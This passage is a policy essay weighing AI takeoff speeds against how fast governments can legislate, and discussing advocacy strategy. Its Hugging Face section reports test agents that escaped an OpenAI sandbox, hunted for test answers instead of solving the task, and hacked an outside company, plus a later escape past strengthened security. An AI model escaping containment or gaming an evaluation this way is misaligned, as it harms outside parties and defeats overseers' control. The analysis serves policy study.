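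Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that greater intelligence will automatically give an AI power over people. They expect much human work to become the supervision of AI systems. They therefore want governments to concentrate on resilience, which means limiting the damage when something goes wrong. For example, email filters can stop a fraudulent message whether a person or an AI wrote it. They think confining advanced AI to a few licensed developers would concentrate power and leave society dependent on those developers' security. In their view, MIRI's moratorium would be a burdensome answer to a problem they don't expect to arise.

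Narayanan and Kapoor's argument counts against the claim that governments will act well, since it implies that the most ambitious policies would do harm. It is convincing about hospitals and factories, where slow adoption delays the benefits of AI but also protects people from bad AI. It is less convincing about harms that don't depend on adoption. Mythos could find flaws in widely used software as soon as Anthropic had trained it, and AI that speeds up AI research can do so inside the company that built it. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that research also needs slow tests in the real world, and that defenders can use the same tools to repair their software first. Anthropic gave defenders that chance with Mythos, but only by keeping the model from everybody else for a while, which is a small version of the restrictions Narayanan and Kapoor distrust.

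Both sides recommend some of the same policies, such as incident reporting and technical experts in government, which are useful whether AI turns out to be ordinary or catastrophic. The disagreement matters most for policies that would sacrifice a lot if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, such as a long worldwide halt.

### When politics is most willing to act

Leicht expects much more political disruption from AI than Narayanan and Kapoor do. He thinks the path from human-level AI to superintelligence will probably take years, and that those years will be the most dangerous time in AI policy. Once AI is replacing office workers on a large scale, politicians will consider drastic measures they would dismiss today. Some would be sensible and others disastrous, and politicians would have to choose among them during a crisis.

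He gives three reasons to expect poor choices. Mass unemployment among educated and politically active people could lead to unsustainable social spending or a crackdown on AI. Countries without access to the best AI could fall behind and become desperate. And slow-moving institutions would have trouble understanding what was happening. Leicht expects so many wake-up calls, about so many different problems, that officials will struggle to tell which ones matter. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* describes the same setting, in which AI makes the world very strange before there is any real danger of extinction, but still considers a slow takeoff more likely to end well.

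If Leicht is right, a government is less likely to act usefully in a gradual takeoff, whereas the invented numbers in the earlier calculation gave it the same chance in both columns. Officials might know more about AI but be less able to use that knowledge. Lowering the chance of useful action from 30 to 10 per cent for a gradual takeoff cuts the chance of success from 12.6 to 4.2 per cent. This contradicts the hope that time during takeoff would be especially valuable.

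Leicht advises people in AI policy to stop designing detailed policies for superintelligence, since nobody knows enough about it, and to protect the ability of governments to make good decisions later. He wants them to work on unemployment with parties and trade unions, spread access to advanced AI between countries, and take government jobs. Spreading access might calm frightened states, but it would also increase the number of developers that any later rule has to cover. Some people also need to work out the details of policy now, because politicians who suddenly want to act tend to reach for proposals that already exist. If careful people have written none, politicians will use someone else's.

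## Is the interval long enough for governments to act?

Leicht's worry about slow institutions depends partly on whether takeoff lasts longer than governments take to respond. Estimates of takeoff length range from a few months to more than ten years. Government response times are easier to measure because legislatures keep records. An attack by OpenAI's own AI agents on another company in July 2026 also showed how officials respond to an AI emergency.

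### How long takeoff might last

Tom Davidson's forecast of a roughly three-year takeoff comes from a model he built at Open Philanthropy in 2023. In the model, AI progress comes from more spending, better chips and better algorithms, and AI speeds up the research as it takes over more of the work. He gave about a 25 per cent chance that AI would go from doing 20 per cent of the economy's mental tasks to doing all of them within a year, a 50 per cent chance within three years, and an 80 per cent chance within ten.

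Davidson's later work at Forethought, a research group, looks at a takeoff driven by software alone, in which AI systems keep finding better algorithms for the chips that already exist. Its length depends heavily on a number called *r*, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Suppose AI does all the research, so that software twice as efficient does research twice as fast. Each doubling then takes

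2<sup>(1 − *r*)/*r*</sup>

times as long as the one before. The table assumes that the first doubling takes four months.

| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 98 months |
| 1 | 1 | 40 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 25 months |
| 2 | 0.71 | 13 months |

Estimates of *r* from past data fall on both sides of 1, so the same starting point could lead to a takeoff of one year or of eight. In 2025 Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated that a software explosion would have about a 60 per cent chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance of compressing more than ten.

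Forethought also summarises the case for rapid change in MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. The total mental work that AI can do is growing more than twentyfold a year. If it doubled only half as often, it would still grow about 4.5-fold a year, or roughly three-million-fold in a decade. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that a century of technological progress could happen in ten years. At that speed, 33 years' worth of ordinary progress would happen during the 40 months that a law might take to pass. But the ten-year figure is for technology in general, and the AI behind it could become superhuman much sooner.

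Some groups, including the AI Futures Project, worry about a very short takeoff. Thomas Larsen, a researcher there, told Axios that he wanted development to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

AI progress in 2026 had not yet accelerated in the way these models allow. Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index of ability, found that the best AI systems improved at a fairly steady rate from late 2024 to September 2026. The pace did not double for a sustained period, even though AI was doing much more of the work inside AI companies.

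Steady progress is weak evidence for a long takeoff, however, because the work AI can't yet speed up limits the pace of the whole project. Suppose writing code takes 30 per cent of the time in a research project, and AI does 80 per cent of that writing almost instantly. The project still takes 76 per cent of the original time, so it goes only 1.3 times as fast. If AI could do 90 per cent of all the work instantly, the project would go ten times as fast, and at 99 per cent it would go a hundred times as fast. Most of the acceleration would come as AI took over the last of the work, so officials who extrapolated from 2026 would fail to predict it.

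People also disagree about whether takeoff has started. AI already beats most people at some kinds of programming and mathematics but fails at tasks that many people find easy, so there may never be a clear moment when it reaches human level. If takeoff has begun and superhuman AI arrives within a year or two, the world economy will hardly have changed beforehand, and Christiano would call that a fast takeoff.

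### How long rules take

The next table compares recent AI laws with some faster measures. A law's time runs from its formal proposal, and a presidential measure's time runs from the event that prompted it. The last column assumes that AI ability doubles every four months, which is roughly the rate that Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in May 2026 for the length of tasks that AI can complete.

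| Measure | Clock starts | Result | Months | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | April 2021 | In force, August 2024 | 40 | 10 |
| EU AI Act, enforcement against general-purpose models | April 2021 | August 2026 | 64 | 16 |
| EU AI Act, first delayed duties for high-risk uses | April 2021 | December 2027 | 80 | 20 |
| California's SB 1047 | February 2024 | Governor vetoed it, September 2024 | 7 | 1.8 |
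| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | In force, January 2026 | 12 | 3 |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | In force, January 2027 | 22 | 5.5 |
| Biden's executive order | November 2022 (ChatGPT) | Signed, October 2023 | 11 | 2.8 |
| Trump's order on advanced AI | April 2026 (Mythos) | Signed, June 2026 | 2 | 0.5 |
| White House accord with AI companies | July 2026 (Hugging Face attack) | Signed, September 2026 | 2 | 0.5 |

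Ten doublings are a 1,024-fold increase. If AI could do tasks that take a person an hour when a law like the EU's was proposed, it could do tasks that take a person about half a working year by the time the law came into force. Progress was slower than this while the EU was negotiating its Act, so the last column applies to a law proposed today.

The table understates how long legislatures take, because it leaves out work done before the formal proposal and time spent on failed attempts. The European Commission published a discussion paper on AI regulation in February 2020, 14 months before it proposed the AI Act. SB 53 took 12 months, but it was state senator Scott Wiener's second attempt at a frontier AI safety law. California took 23 months to get such a law into force, counted from the introduction of his first attempt, SB 1047.

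One defeat can delay a bill by a year, as in Utah. The bill that the White House pressed Doug Fiefia to drop would have required large AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It cleared a state House committee without dissent, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), but died in the state Senate. Fiefia plans to try again in the next session. If AI capabilities double every four months, they will double three times before then.

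But legislators can add new subjects to a bill they are already considering. The EU's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no rules for general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT, and negotiators added them later. If they had started a separate law after ChatGPT came out, it would probably have come into force much later than the AI Act did in August 2024.

Presidents are much faster, but their measures are weaker. The June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House), is nearly identical to a draft that leaked on 22 May (Pompilio, *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, 2026). It gives agencies 30 or 60 days for tasks such as expanding the hiring of cybersecurity specialists. But early access to new models is voluntary under the order, and the access period shrank from 90 days in earlier drafts to 30, according to Washington Technology's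 *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

Executive orders are also easy to undo. Biden's took 11 months to appear and lasted less than 15 months. According to the notes in *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*, a later order required officials to immediately review everything agencies had done under Biden's. In a takeoff of several years, an election could easily come between a government's first response and the time when the response matters most.

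### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit flaws in software. It ran them with reduced safeguards inside a *sandbox*, a computing environment meant to be isolated from the internet. Some of the agents got out and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

Hugging Face later recovered records of about 17,600 actions the agents took between 9 and 13 July, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Hugging Face's investigators believe that an agent guessed the site might hold the answers to the test and went looking for them instead of solving the assigned problem. The agents exploited two flaws in the site's software and spent about two and a half days inside its systems. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*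 reports that the research institute METR found roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face directly, while earlier accounts had suggested one or two.

*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) shows that OpenAI did not at first know it was involved in the attack on Hugging Face. After Hugging Face announced on 16 July that autonomous AI agents had attacked it, OpenAI got in touch to ask whether OpenAI was affected. On 19 July OpenAI discovered an attack on its own internal systems, connected it to the tests, and began cancelling the stolen credentials. On 20 July it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials too. OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same attack only when it learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them. It told the public on 21 July.

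Eleven days passed between the first recovered action and OpenAI learning that its agents were responsible. A regulator with the power to shut the test down could not have done so in that time, because nobody knew which company to contact. The public found out because the agents had harmed an outside company that chose to report it. If they had damaged only OpenAI's systems, the public might have heard much later or not at all.

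Politicians reacted quickly. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced an AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. On 9 September Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry, citing "new, disturbing evidence", according to Reuters' *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack* (2026). ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) reports that Republican and Democratic senators separately demanded information.

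By 29 July, Hugging Face had published an in-depth report, while OpenAI had given only seven bullet points (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). OpenAI published its full 37-page report on 26 August, and METR and Redwood Research published 91 pages the same day. But OpenAI had asked the two outside groups to look only at 7 to 13 July (Fortune, 2026, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*), so their analysis could not show how common such escapes were. OpenAI found that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe. It monitored its customers' use better than its own experiments, which is a reason for regulators to look inside laboratories as well as at products.

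There was another escape on 20 September. California alleges that an agent in a training run got past OpenAI's strengthened security and used an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for two more hours before people stepped in.

On 29 September the leaders or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. They promised internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Days later Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, which warned developers in October that they must report serious incidents or face unspecified consequences.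 By November the Force had changed its approach, and its officials urged agencies to limit companies' legal liability for such incidents for 12 months to encourage reporting, according to Shorouk News, an Egyptian newspaper relaying a Bloomberg report.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, acted more forcefully, opening a formal investigation and subpoenaing OpenAI at the end of September. He and attorneys general from both parties had also asked Congress to regulate large AI models immediately, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued OpenAI on 16 November.

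In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly reported 27 such incidents. The office also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. No court has tested these claims. An OpenAI spokesman told the Associated Press that the suit singled out one company for a problem that every major AI laboratory had found (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

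Bonta sued under public nuisance and unfair competition laws much older than ChatGPT, so he didn't have to wait for a legislature. But he took almost four months to file, and a lawsuit can take years. By early December, Congress had not passed any new requirement in response to the attack.

The case is good evidence that governments can notice a loss of control before it becomes catastrophic. That was less clear after Mythos, when officials were mainly worried about what hackers might do with the model. But governments can notice an incident without agreeing on its cause. In his complaint, Bonta dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and blames OpenAI for testing dangerous models carelessly. Someone who accepts that account will want better sandboxes and monitoring, which would help, but may see no reason to limit how capable AI becomes.

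### Takeoffs of one, three and ten years

Officials who recognise the danger a quarter of the way through takeoff would have nine months left if takeoff lasts one year, 27 months if it lasts three, and 90 months if it lasts ten. The table uses the response times above and, for treaties, the roughly 55 months between the first American draft of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1965 and its entry into force in 1970.

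| Route | Months needed | One-year takeoff | Three-year takeoff | Ten-year takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order or voluntary accord | 2 to 11 | Usually finishes | Finishes | Finishes |
| State law | 12 to 23 | Too late | Finishes, with room for one failed attempt | Finishes |
| Law like the EU's, in force | 40 | Too late | Too late | Finishes |
| Treaty | 55 | Too late | Too late | Finishes |
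| Law like the EU's, with most duties in effect | 80 | Too late | Too late | Finishes with ten months to spare |

In a one-year takeoff, governments have little beyond existing laws and whatever a president can sign. If takeoff lasts ten years, they have time for nearly everything, even if they make some mistakes. The three-year case is the hardest to judge. California could pass a law, even if the first bill were vetoed, but a new law on the scale of the EU's would arrive more than a year after takeoff ended.

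If officials lose the first quarter of a takeoff, a law that takes 12 months needs a takeoff of at least 16 months. Interpolating between Davidson's 2023 odds gives a rough estimate of the chance of that, about two in three. A law that takes 40 months needs a takeoff of about four and a half years, and the chance of that is roughly two in five. These odds include fast takeoffs, so someone confident of a gradual one should put both chances higher.

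A rule can also be enacted in time and still do very little. SB 53's disclosure duties would not stop a company from training a dangerous model. Measures that would prevent such training are closer to a treaty than to a state transparency law.

Acceleration makes the last months of takeoff especially important. In the software explosion with *r* at 1.2, each doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the last. The first 27 months of a three-year takeoff would contain between 11 and 12 doublings, and the last nine months about 23, unless AI reached some limit first. If a legislature finished its work at month 27, with nine months left, its definitions and deadlines would still go out of date in weeks.

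### Powers granted in advance

Governments can respond faster if they pass laws before they need them. Winter and Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* that governments can prepare to regulate before deciding what to require. They recommend giving agencies technical staff, authority to demand information, and legal definitions that officials can update without a new statute. They also recommend protecting employees who report dangers. They expect these measures to cost taxpayers some money and AI companies almost nothing.

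The EU AI Act gives the Commission limited power to update the law's rules. The Commission can change the compute threshold without sending the whole law back through Parliament and the member states. An agency with that kind of power could act within months during a three-year takeoff, even if three years were too short to pass a new statute.

Winter and Bullock's claim about costs is less convincing for stronger powers. A company would reasonably worry about a minister who could switch off its main product at short notice. A government could also use a vague emergency power to punish a company it disliked or to take over its AI. Those are reasons to debate the limits of such a power now, since nobody will have time to do so carefully during a crisis.

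The AI Kill Switch Act shows how hard it is to draft a government power for an event before it happens, or even afterward. The bill would have the Department of Homeland Security require developers to maintain the ability to shut down their systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Companies would have to report incidents within 15 days, and the department could then order a slowdown or shutdown. Companies that defied an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day.

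However, the bill covers only systems that companies offer to others, and it excludes incidents during structured testing. The Hugging Face attack began in a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released, so the bill might not have applied to the event that prompted it. A system must also have cost more than $100 million to train and, if its operator offers it to others, have earned at least $500 million in the previous year. A new model could be dangerous well before it had a year of sales.

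The timing is more encouraging. Lieu hoped to pass the bill before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and officials would then have 90 days to write the rules. If the president signed the bill on 3 January, the rules would be due in early April, about eight and a half months after OpenAI disclosed the attack. That would be very fast for a binding federal law, but still about two doublings. In late November the bill was in committee, though House Democrats had just elected Lieu to their leadership. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), sees support in both parties for safety bills but thinks divided government makes their timing uncertain.

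Some lawmakers are trying to shorten the time it takes to understand AI developments before legislating. Lau and colleagues report that more than two dozen House members have formed an AI safety caucus to investigate serious incidents quickly and advise Congress. The caucus can't order a company to do anything, but it could shorten delays like the weeks it took Congress to understand what had happened at OpenAI. Representative Lori Trahan is also rewriting the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill on advanced AI, to require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors. That would give officials a better chance of noticing the start of a software explosion.

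An earlier draft from Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte might have made governments slower to act. It would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports Fiefia's objection that "Three years is a lifetime in AI". Three years is nine doublings at the rate in the table, and so far the only binding American safety laws for the largest models have come from state legislatures. At the same event Matt Schruers, who represents technology companies, argued for one national standard because conflicting state laws are expensive to follow. A strong federal law would also protect people in states that have not passed their own. But if Congress blocked state laws first and then failed to agree on strong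 rules, it would have closed off a route that takes one or two years and left only slower ones. Trahan's newer version would let stricter state laws stand.

### Slowing takeoff down

The other way to give governments enough time is to lengthen takeoff. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, by then Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate how fast it moves, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic promised to do the first unilaterally, and Altman said OpenAI would match it. Such evaluators might have noticed the July escape sooner, which would shorten response time, but their presence alone doesn't slow AI down. The other two proposals would slow it, but they need agreement among rivals. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving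 its AI models* reports that Trump has resisted the idea of a slowdown.

Even a partial slowdown could give governments enough time to act. Suppose takeoff consists of ten doublings over 40 months, and a law takes 40 months to put in place. Officials who notice a quarter of the way through have only 30 months left, which is too few. If companies took eight months for each doubling instead of four, officials who noticed a quarter of the way through would have 60 months left and could finish the law with 20 months to spare.

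The AI Futures Project wants a much longer delay, until 2040. It proposes that the United States and China agree to a slowdown that each can verify, and that several companies in several countries then move slowly towards superintelligence. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the proposal, told Axios that companies should be transparent about "everything but the model weights", so that outsiders could check their work. Thirteen years would give a legislature time to pass a law, even as slowly as the EU did, and then pass another to correct its faults.

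But the agreement would itself take time to negotiate. If negotiations took as long as those for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and started only when a one-year takeoff was visible, they would finish more than three years after the takeoff ended. To finish in time, negotiators would have to start before takeoff, when the evidence of danger is weaker and fewer voters are frightened. Kokotajlo accepts that governments will probably not listen, but says it is still worth recommending what would actually be good.

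## Persuading officials or persuading the public

People who want governments to prepare before takeoff disagree about whom to persuade. For most of AI safety's history they talked to officials, researchers and AI companies, usually in private. Activists call this the *inside game*. The *outside game* pressures the same institutions through protests, publicity and voters. Since a mass movement usually takes years to build, the choice depends partly on how soon takeoff will start and how long it will last.

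### Reasons for avoiding publicity

Open Philanthropy worried about attracting attention to AI risks even as it made them a priority. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Karnofsky warned that raising the profile of the risks could lead to crude or inaccurate media coverage, which he thought had already happened to some degree. Such coverage could lead to premature regulation. AI researchers who opposed the regulation might then become hostile to any discussion of the risks, and Karnofsky wanted leading researchers to do much of the safety work.

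He thought that regulating AI in 2016 would probably be unhelpful, because it would slow down useful systems that posed few risks, or drive research underground or abroad. He also thought that people paid to study how criminals or dictators might misuse AI would have an incentive to attract as much attention as possible to the subject, even if the attention did harm. But he was interested in funding institutions that could advise on when governments should intervene, even if they only argued against intervention for the foreseeable future.

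This caution made sense given his forecast. He saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI as important as the industrial revolution would arrive within 20 years, but thought it could also be over a century away. Regulators who started in 2016 might have spent decades restricting harmless software. He also expected many people to become intensely aware of the risks once such AI was very close. If so, advocates could safely wait, as long as takeoff was gradual enough for people to see it coming.

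Another fear was that publicity would make more people want to build powerful AI. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, the early field avoided political attention partly because it might start a race to superintelligence, and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* did help motivate the founding of OpenAI. But OpenAI's founders were technologists and investors, the kind of people the inside game was meant to reach, so the example illustrates the risk of persuading elites at least as much as the risk of persuading the public.

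### The 2022 contest for short arguments

Some people in AI safety disliked persuasion itself. In 2022 *$20K in prizes AI safety arguments competition* offered money for paragraphs and one-line arguments that AI risk is real and important. The organisers wanted to reach policymakers, technology executives and machine-learning researchers, and planned to test the arguments on each group. They did not list the general public as an audience.

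Even so, the announcement got a hostile reception on LessWrong. One reader complained that the prizes would reward arguments for being convincing instead of true, and would pay for only one side of the case, but allowed that the contest might still be worth running. The site's moderators moved the announcement off the front page, which they reserve for posts that try to explain something.

Defenders replied that if human survival depended on political persuasion, it would be strange for the people who knew the arguments best to refuse to help. The organisers said they would reject misleading entries. Some critics suggested spending half the prize money on arguments against AI safety, but others thought this would just pay for the opposition's slogans. Another proposal was to test whether people who had heard an argument could explain the position accurately, which would reward understanding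 as well as agreement.

The contest drew more than 800 entries, and some of them justified the complaint. One gave experts' supposed estimate of the chance of extinction, with a question mark after the number. Another recommended illustrating every argument with images from DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, because of their emotional power. But plenty of entries were short and reasonable, so brevity alone doesn't make an argument dishonest. Because officials also rely on short arguments, an advocate can't avoid the problem by talking only to them.

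### The case for a mass movement

Holly Elmore, who came to AI from animal advocacy and runs PauseAI US, argued for public campaigning in 2023. She thought AI safety had specialised in persuading insiders partly because, before ChatGPT, hardly anyone else would listen. Animal advocates had long used public pressure as well. A meat company is more likely to sign a modest welfare pledge with one group if another group is protesting outside its offices. Elmore argued that public pressure could likewise help legislators resist industry lobbyists and make AI companies eager to let outside evaluators test their models.

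Elmore also thought slow government could be useful. American environmental law requires federal agencies to assess the effects of certain projects before work begins, which takes 3.4 years on average. A delay of that length would be extremely valuable if AI could cause a catastrophe within five years, though people usually see such delays as a drawback of regulation.

She wanted campaigners to ask for a worldwide pause on frontier AI until it was safe to continue. A pause is easier to explain than alignment and harder to distort than a general call for regulation. It also shifts the burden of proof to developers, who must show that their systems are safe. She left the details to legislators, who would rewrite any proposal anyway.

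Some people preferred to wait and pause AI just short of superintelligence, when researchers could study the most relevant systems. Elmore answered that nobody knows where that point is or how long it will take to win support for stopping there. By then, people might also depend on AI too much to accept a pause.

She acknowledged that a cap on computing power could create an overhang if algorithms kept improving, so that AI ability might jump when the pause ended. To prevent this, she preferred to raise the cap in small, scheduled steps. Without something like that, a pause intended to give governments more time could make takeoff faster.

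In 2025 a series of posts on LessWrong made a related argument, drawing on the experience of the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), which lobbied Congress for a model AI safety bill. The posts estimated that American AI governance had three researchers for every advocate, and argued that advocates should outnumber researchers. Executives who release a model too early gain much of the profit and bear little of the harm. The posts argued that researchers already understand this problem well enough, and that fixing it requires political effort.

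The series put the cost of strict safety rules at about $1 billion a year for the industry and $60 million for the government. If the rules gave even a 0.1 per cent chance of preventing a billion deaths, and each life were worth only $1 million, the expected benefit would be $1 trillion. That is a good argument for the rules, but a donor to an advocacy group also needs to know how much the group raises the chance that the rules pass.

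CAIP spent much of its effort on congressional staff, so someone can accept its case for advocacy without wanting a mass movement. Technical researchers don't necessarily make good lobbyists. As one reader pointed out, technical research and lobbying compete for money more than for people.

### The campaigns in late 2026

Most of the protest groups are still small. Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*, a reprint of a Guardian report from October 2026, describes PauseAI as a confederation of groups in 17 countries and puts the membership of the British group Pull The Plug at about 300. Enikos' *«Stop The AI Race»* reports about 150 people at a San Francisco rally in November. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists 18 partner organisations, including a nurses' union, for a walkout on 20 October.

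| Group | Main demand | Main methods |
|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | A pause in developing the most powerful AI | Legal protests, leaflets and lobbying |
| Stop AI | An end to the development of AGI | Civil disobedience, including blockades of OpenAI's offices |
| Pull The Plug | Binding citizens' assemblies on AI, paid for by the British government | Disrupting industry events, and rallies |
| Stop the AI Race | A treaty between the United States and China banning superintelligence | Rallies outside AI companies |
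| Irreplaceable | An immediate freeze on AI | Walkouts and petitions |
| ControlAI | Binding rules for the most powerful AI and a ban on superintelligence | Briefing legislators and helping voters write to them |

The groups also differ in what they say about AI. Stop AI's slogans include "Stop AI or We're All Gonna Die", according to Techdirt. Pull The Plug says that it is not against AI and that it wants ordinary people to decide how AI develops.

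Many of them have little money. In 2023 Elmore was raising funds for little more than her own salary, far less than the industry's super PACs later raised. Pull The Plug's organisers say the group has an anonymous backer who works in the AI industry.

Stop the AI Race has changed its demand as it has grown. In March 2026 it asked the heads of AI companies to promise a pause if all the others paused too. That condition would protect a cautious company from its competitors, but it would not stop rival countries from overtaking a cautious one. By November the group was asking for a treaty.

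ControlAI, a nonprofit based in London, tries to persuade both officials and the public. By December 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed its call for binding rules.

Recruiting well-known people is another way to bring the two together. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support for building it and broad scientific agreement that it would be safe. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist. The statement goes further than most safety proposals because it would require public consent even if scientists had solved the technical problem.

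In 2026 more than a thousand AI company employees called for a possible slowdown. They are unusually well placed to apply both public and inside pressure, because they can speak to the public as experts and threaten to leave companies that need them.

### Whether officials act without voters

Persuading officials has produced results. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits this approach with the transparency rules in Biden's executive order, Britain's AI Security Institute and parts of the EU AI Act. But the EU delayed part of its Act. Trump also cancelled Biden's order, and he could do so without facing a mass movement because none had backed these measures.

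If takeoff lasts one year, a rule needs to last only that long, and campaigners would have little time to build a movement, so persuading officials is the better choice. A ten-year takeoff would include at least two American presidential elections, any of which could undo the policies those officials adopted. Public support would then be much more valuable, because it can outlast a sympathetic official's time in office.

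The choice of audience also depends on what advocates are asking for. An official can arrange voluntary safety tests with a few companies, but would find it very hard to impose a worldwide moratorium without public backing. This helps explain why Elmore and MIRI turned to the public even though they took very short timelines seriously.

Insiders also have trouble winning the public's trust. Daniel Filan, a researcher at METR, compared AI safety's position to a world in which people worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies. Elmore thought many voters would find it odd that someone who considered AI dangerous would help build it. Such suspicion may not matter to an official who knows the people involved, but it makes a public campaign harder if insiders try to start one late.

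### Whether to campaign on extinction

Campaigners who want a large movement have to decide whether to lead with extinction, which came last among the public's worries about AI in a poll cited by Transformer. John Sherman runs GuardRail Now, a nonprofit that explains extinction risk to the public. He recommends introducing the risk through people's worries about their children, their jobs or a nearby data centre. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First calls those worries symptoms of a deeper problem, which he thinks is a group of billionaires with too much power and no restraints.

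Local issues do attract people. At least 21 data centres are planned in Scotland, and the supporter list of a rural conservation charity there has grown from 400 to 4,000. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, found that passers-by at a London tube station were keen to talk to him. They mentioned children losing the ability to think and colleagues doing sloppy work with AI. Younger people were more likely to mention AI killing everyone.

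Leicht objects that a movement built around everyone's concerns may drop the issue of extinction when it negotiates. A former climate activist who now works in AI said that AI safety researchers and other opponents of AI disagree about, for example, data centres' water use.

Some demands would help with several problems at once. WeMove Europe's *AI should serve us, not tech billionaires!* (2026) calls for stronger data protection and legal liability, and for a temporary pause on dangerous AI until independent evaluators find it safe. The pause would slow both job losses and the approach of superintelligence, while data protection alone would do almost nothing to reduce the risk of extinction.

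The best message depends on takeoff speed. In a gradual takeoff, AI could put many people out of work years before it threatened to escape control, so a campaign about jobs would grow as the danger grew. In a fast takeoff, the danger might come before any large wave of job losses, and campaigners would have to rely on the argument about extinction. Even in a gradual takeoff, a jobs campaign might not reduce the danger, because governments could pay workers who lost their jobs and let AI development continue.

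### Whether anyone can steer a movement

Leicht is more worried that nobody can control what a popular movement will demand. He thinks AI safety's main political assets are the credibility of its experts and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run movement could damage both. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, thinks people in technical and policy work underestimate how well the public can understand complicated subjects.

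The most likely way for a movement to go wrong is for AI safety to become one party's cause. Elmore imagined Trump adopting the slogan "Pause AI" and his opponents rejecting the idea because it was his. To avoid this, CAIP wanted bills to have sponsors from both parties, and thought that about four hours of training would teach most advocates to avoid partisan language.

One reader of CAIP's series replied that AI safety had already become partisan without a mass movement, because Republicans opposed what the Biden administration had adopted. Persuading officials is especially prone to this problem, because an executive order can't have co-sponsors from the other party. Other readers thought Republican opposition was weak, and the bipartisan bills after the Hugging Face attack suggest they were at least partly right.

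Elmore hoped that a broad coalition would make the cause harder to label. But Irreplaceable's partners include the Women's March, the Sunrise Movement and Schools Drop ICE, whose supporters are probably mostly on the left. A coalition of 18 such groups could reach many people and still persuade few Republican legislators. The 2025 superintelligence statement had far fewer organisations behind it, but people from both ends of American politics signed it.

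A gradual takeoff would give organisers time to notice that a demand was useless or divisive and change it, as Stop the AI Race did between March and November. In a shorter takeoff, politicians might adopt whichever demand was popular when they became frightened.

### Violence by individuals

In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man, who had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord server over the previous couple of years. PauseAI condemned the attack and all other violence. About five months earlier, OpenAI had locked down its offices because of a threat that the authorities attributed to an activist, reportedly a senior member of Stop AI. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence then.

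In Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026), the critic Weiss-Blatt argues that when prominent people keep insisting extinction is imminent, anxious young followers may turn to violence even if nobody tells them to. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, cautions in Fortune against confusing people who want to destroy technology with those who want to regulate or pause it.

Both could be right. A peaceful group can't fully control how a desperate person reacts to its warnings, but silence wouldn't necessarily prevent violence either. In the same month as the attack on Altman's house, someone fired shots into an Indianapolis politician's home in protest at plans for a data centre. Transformer also suggests that organised politics gives angry people something better to do, and notes that decades of climate activism have led to few attacks on oil executives.

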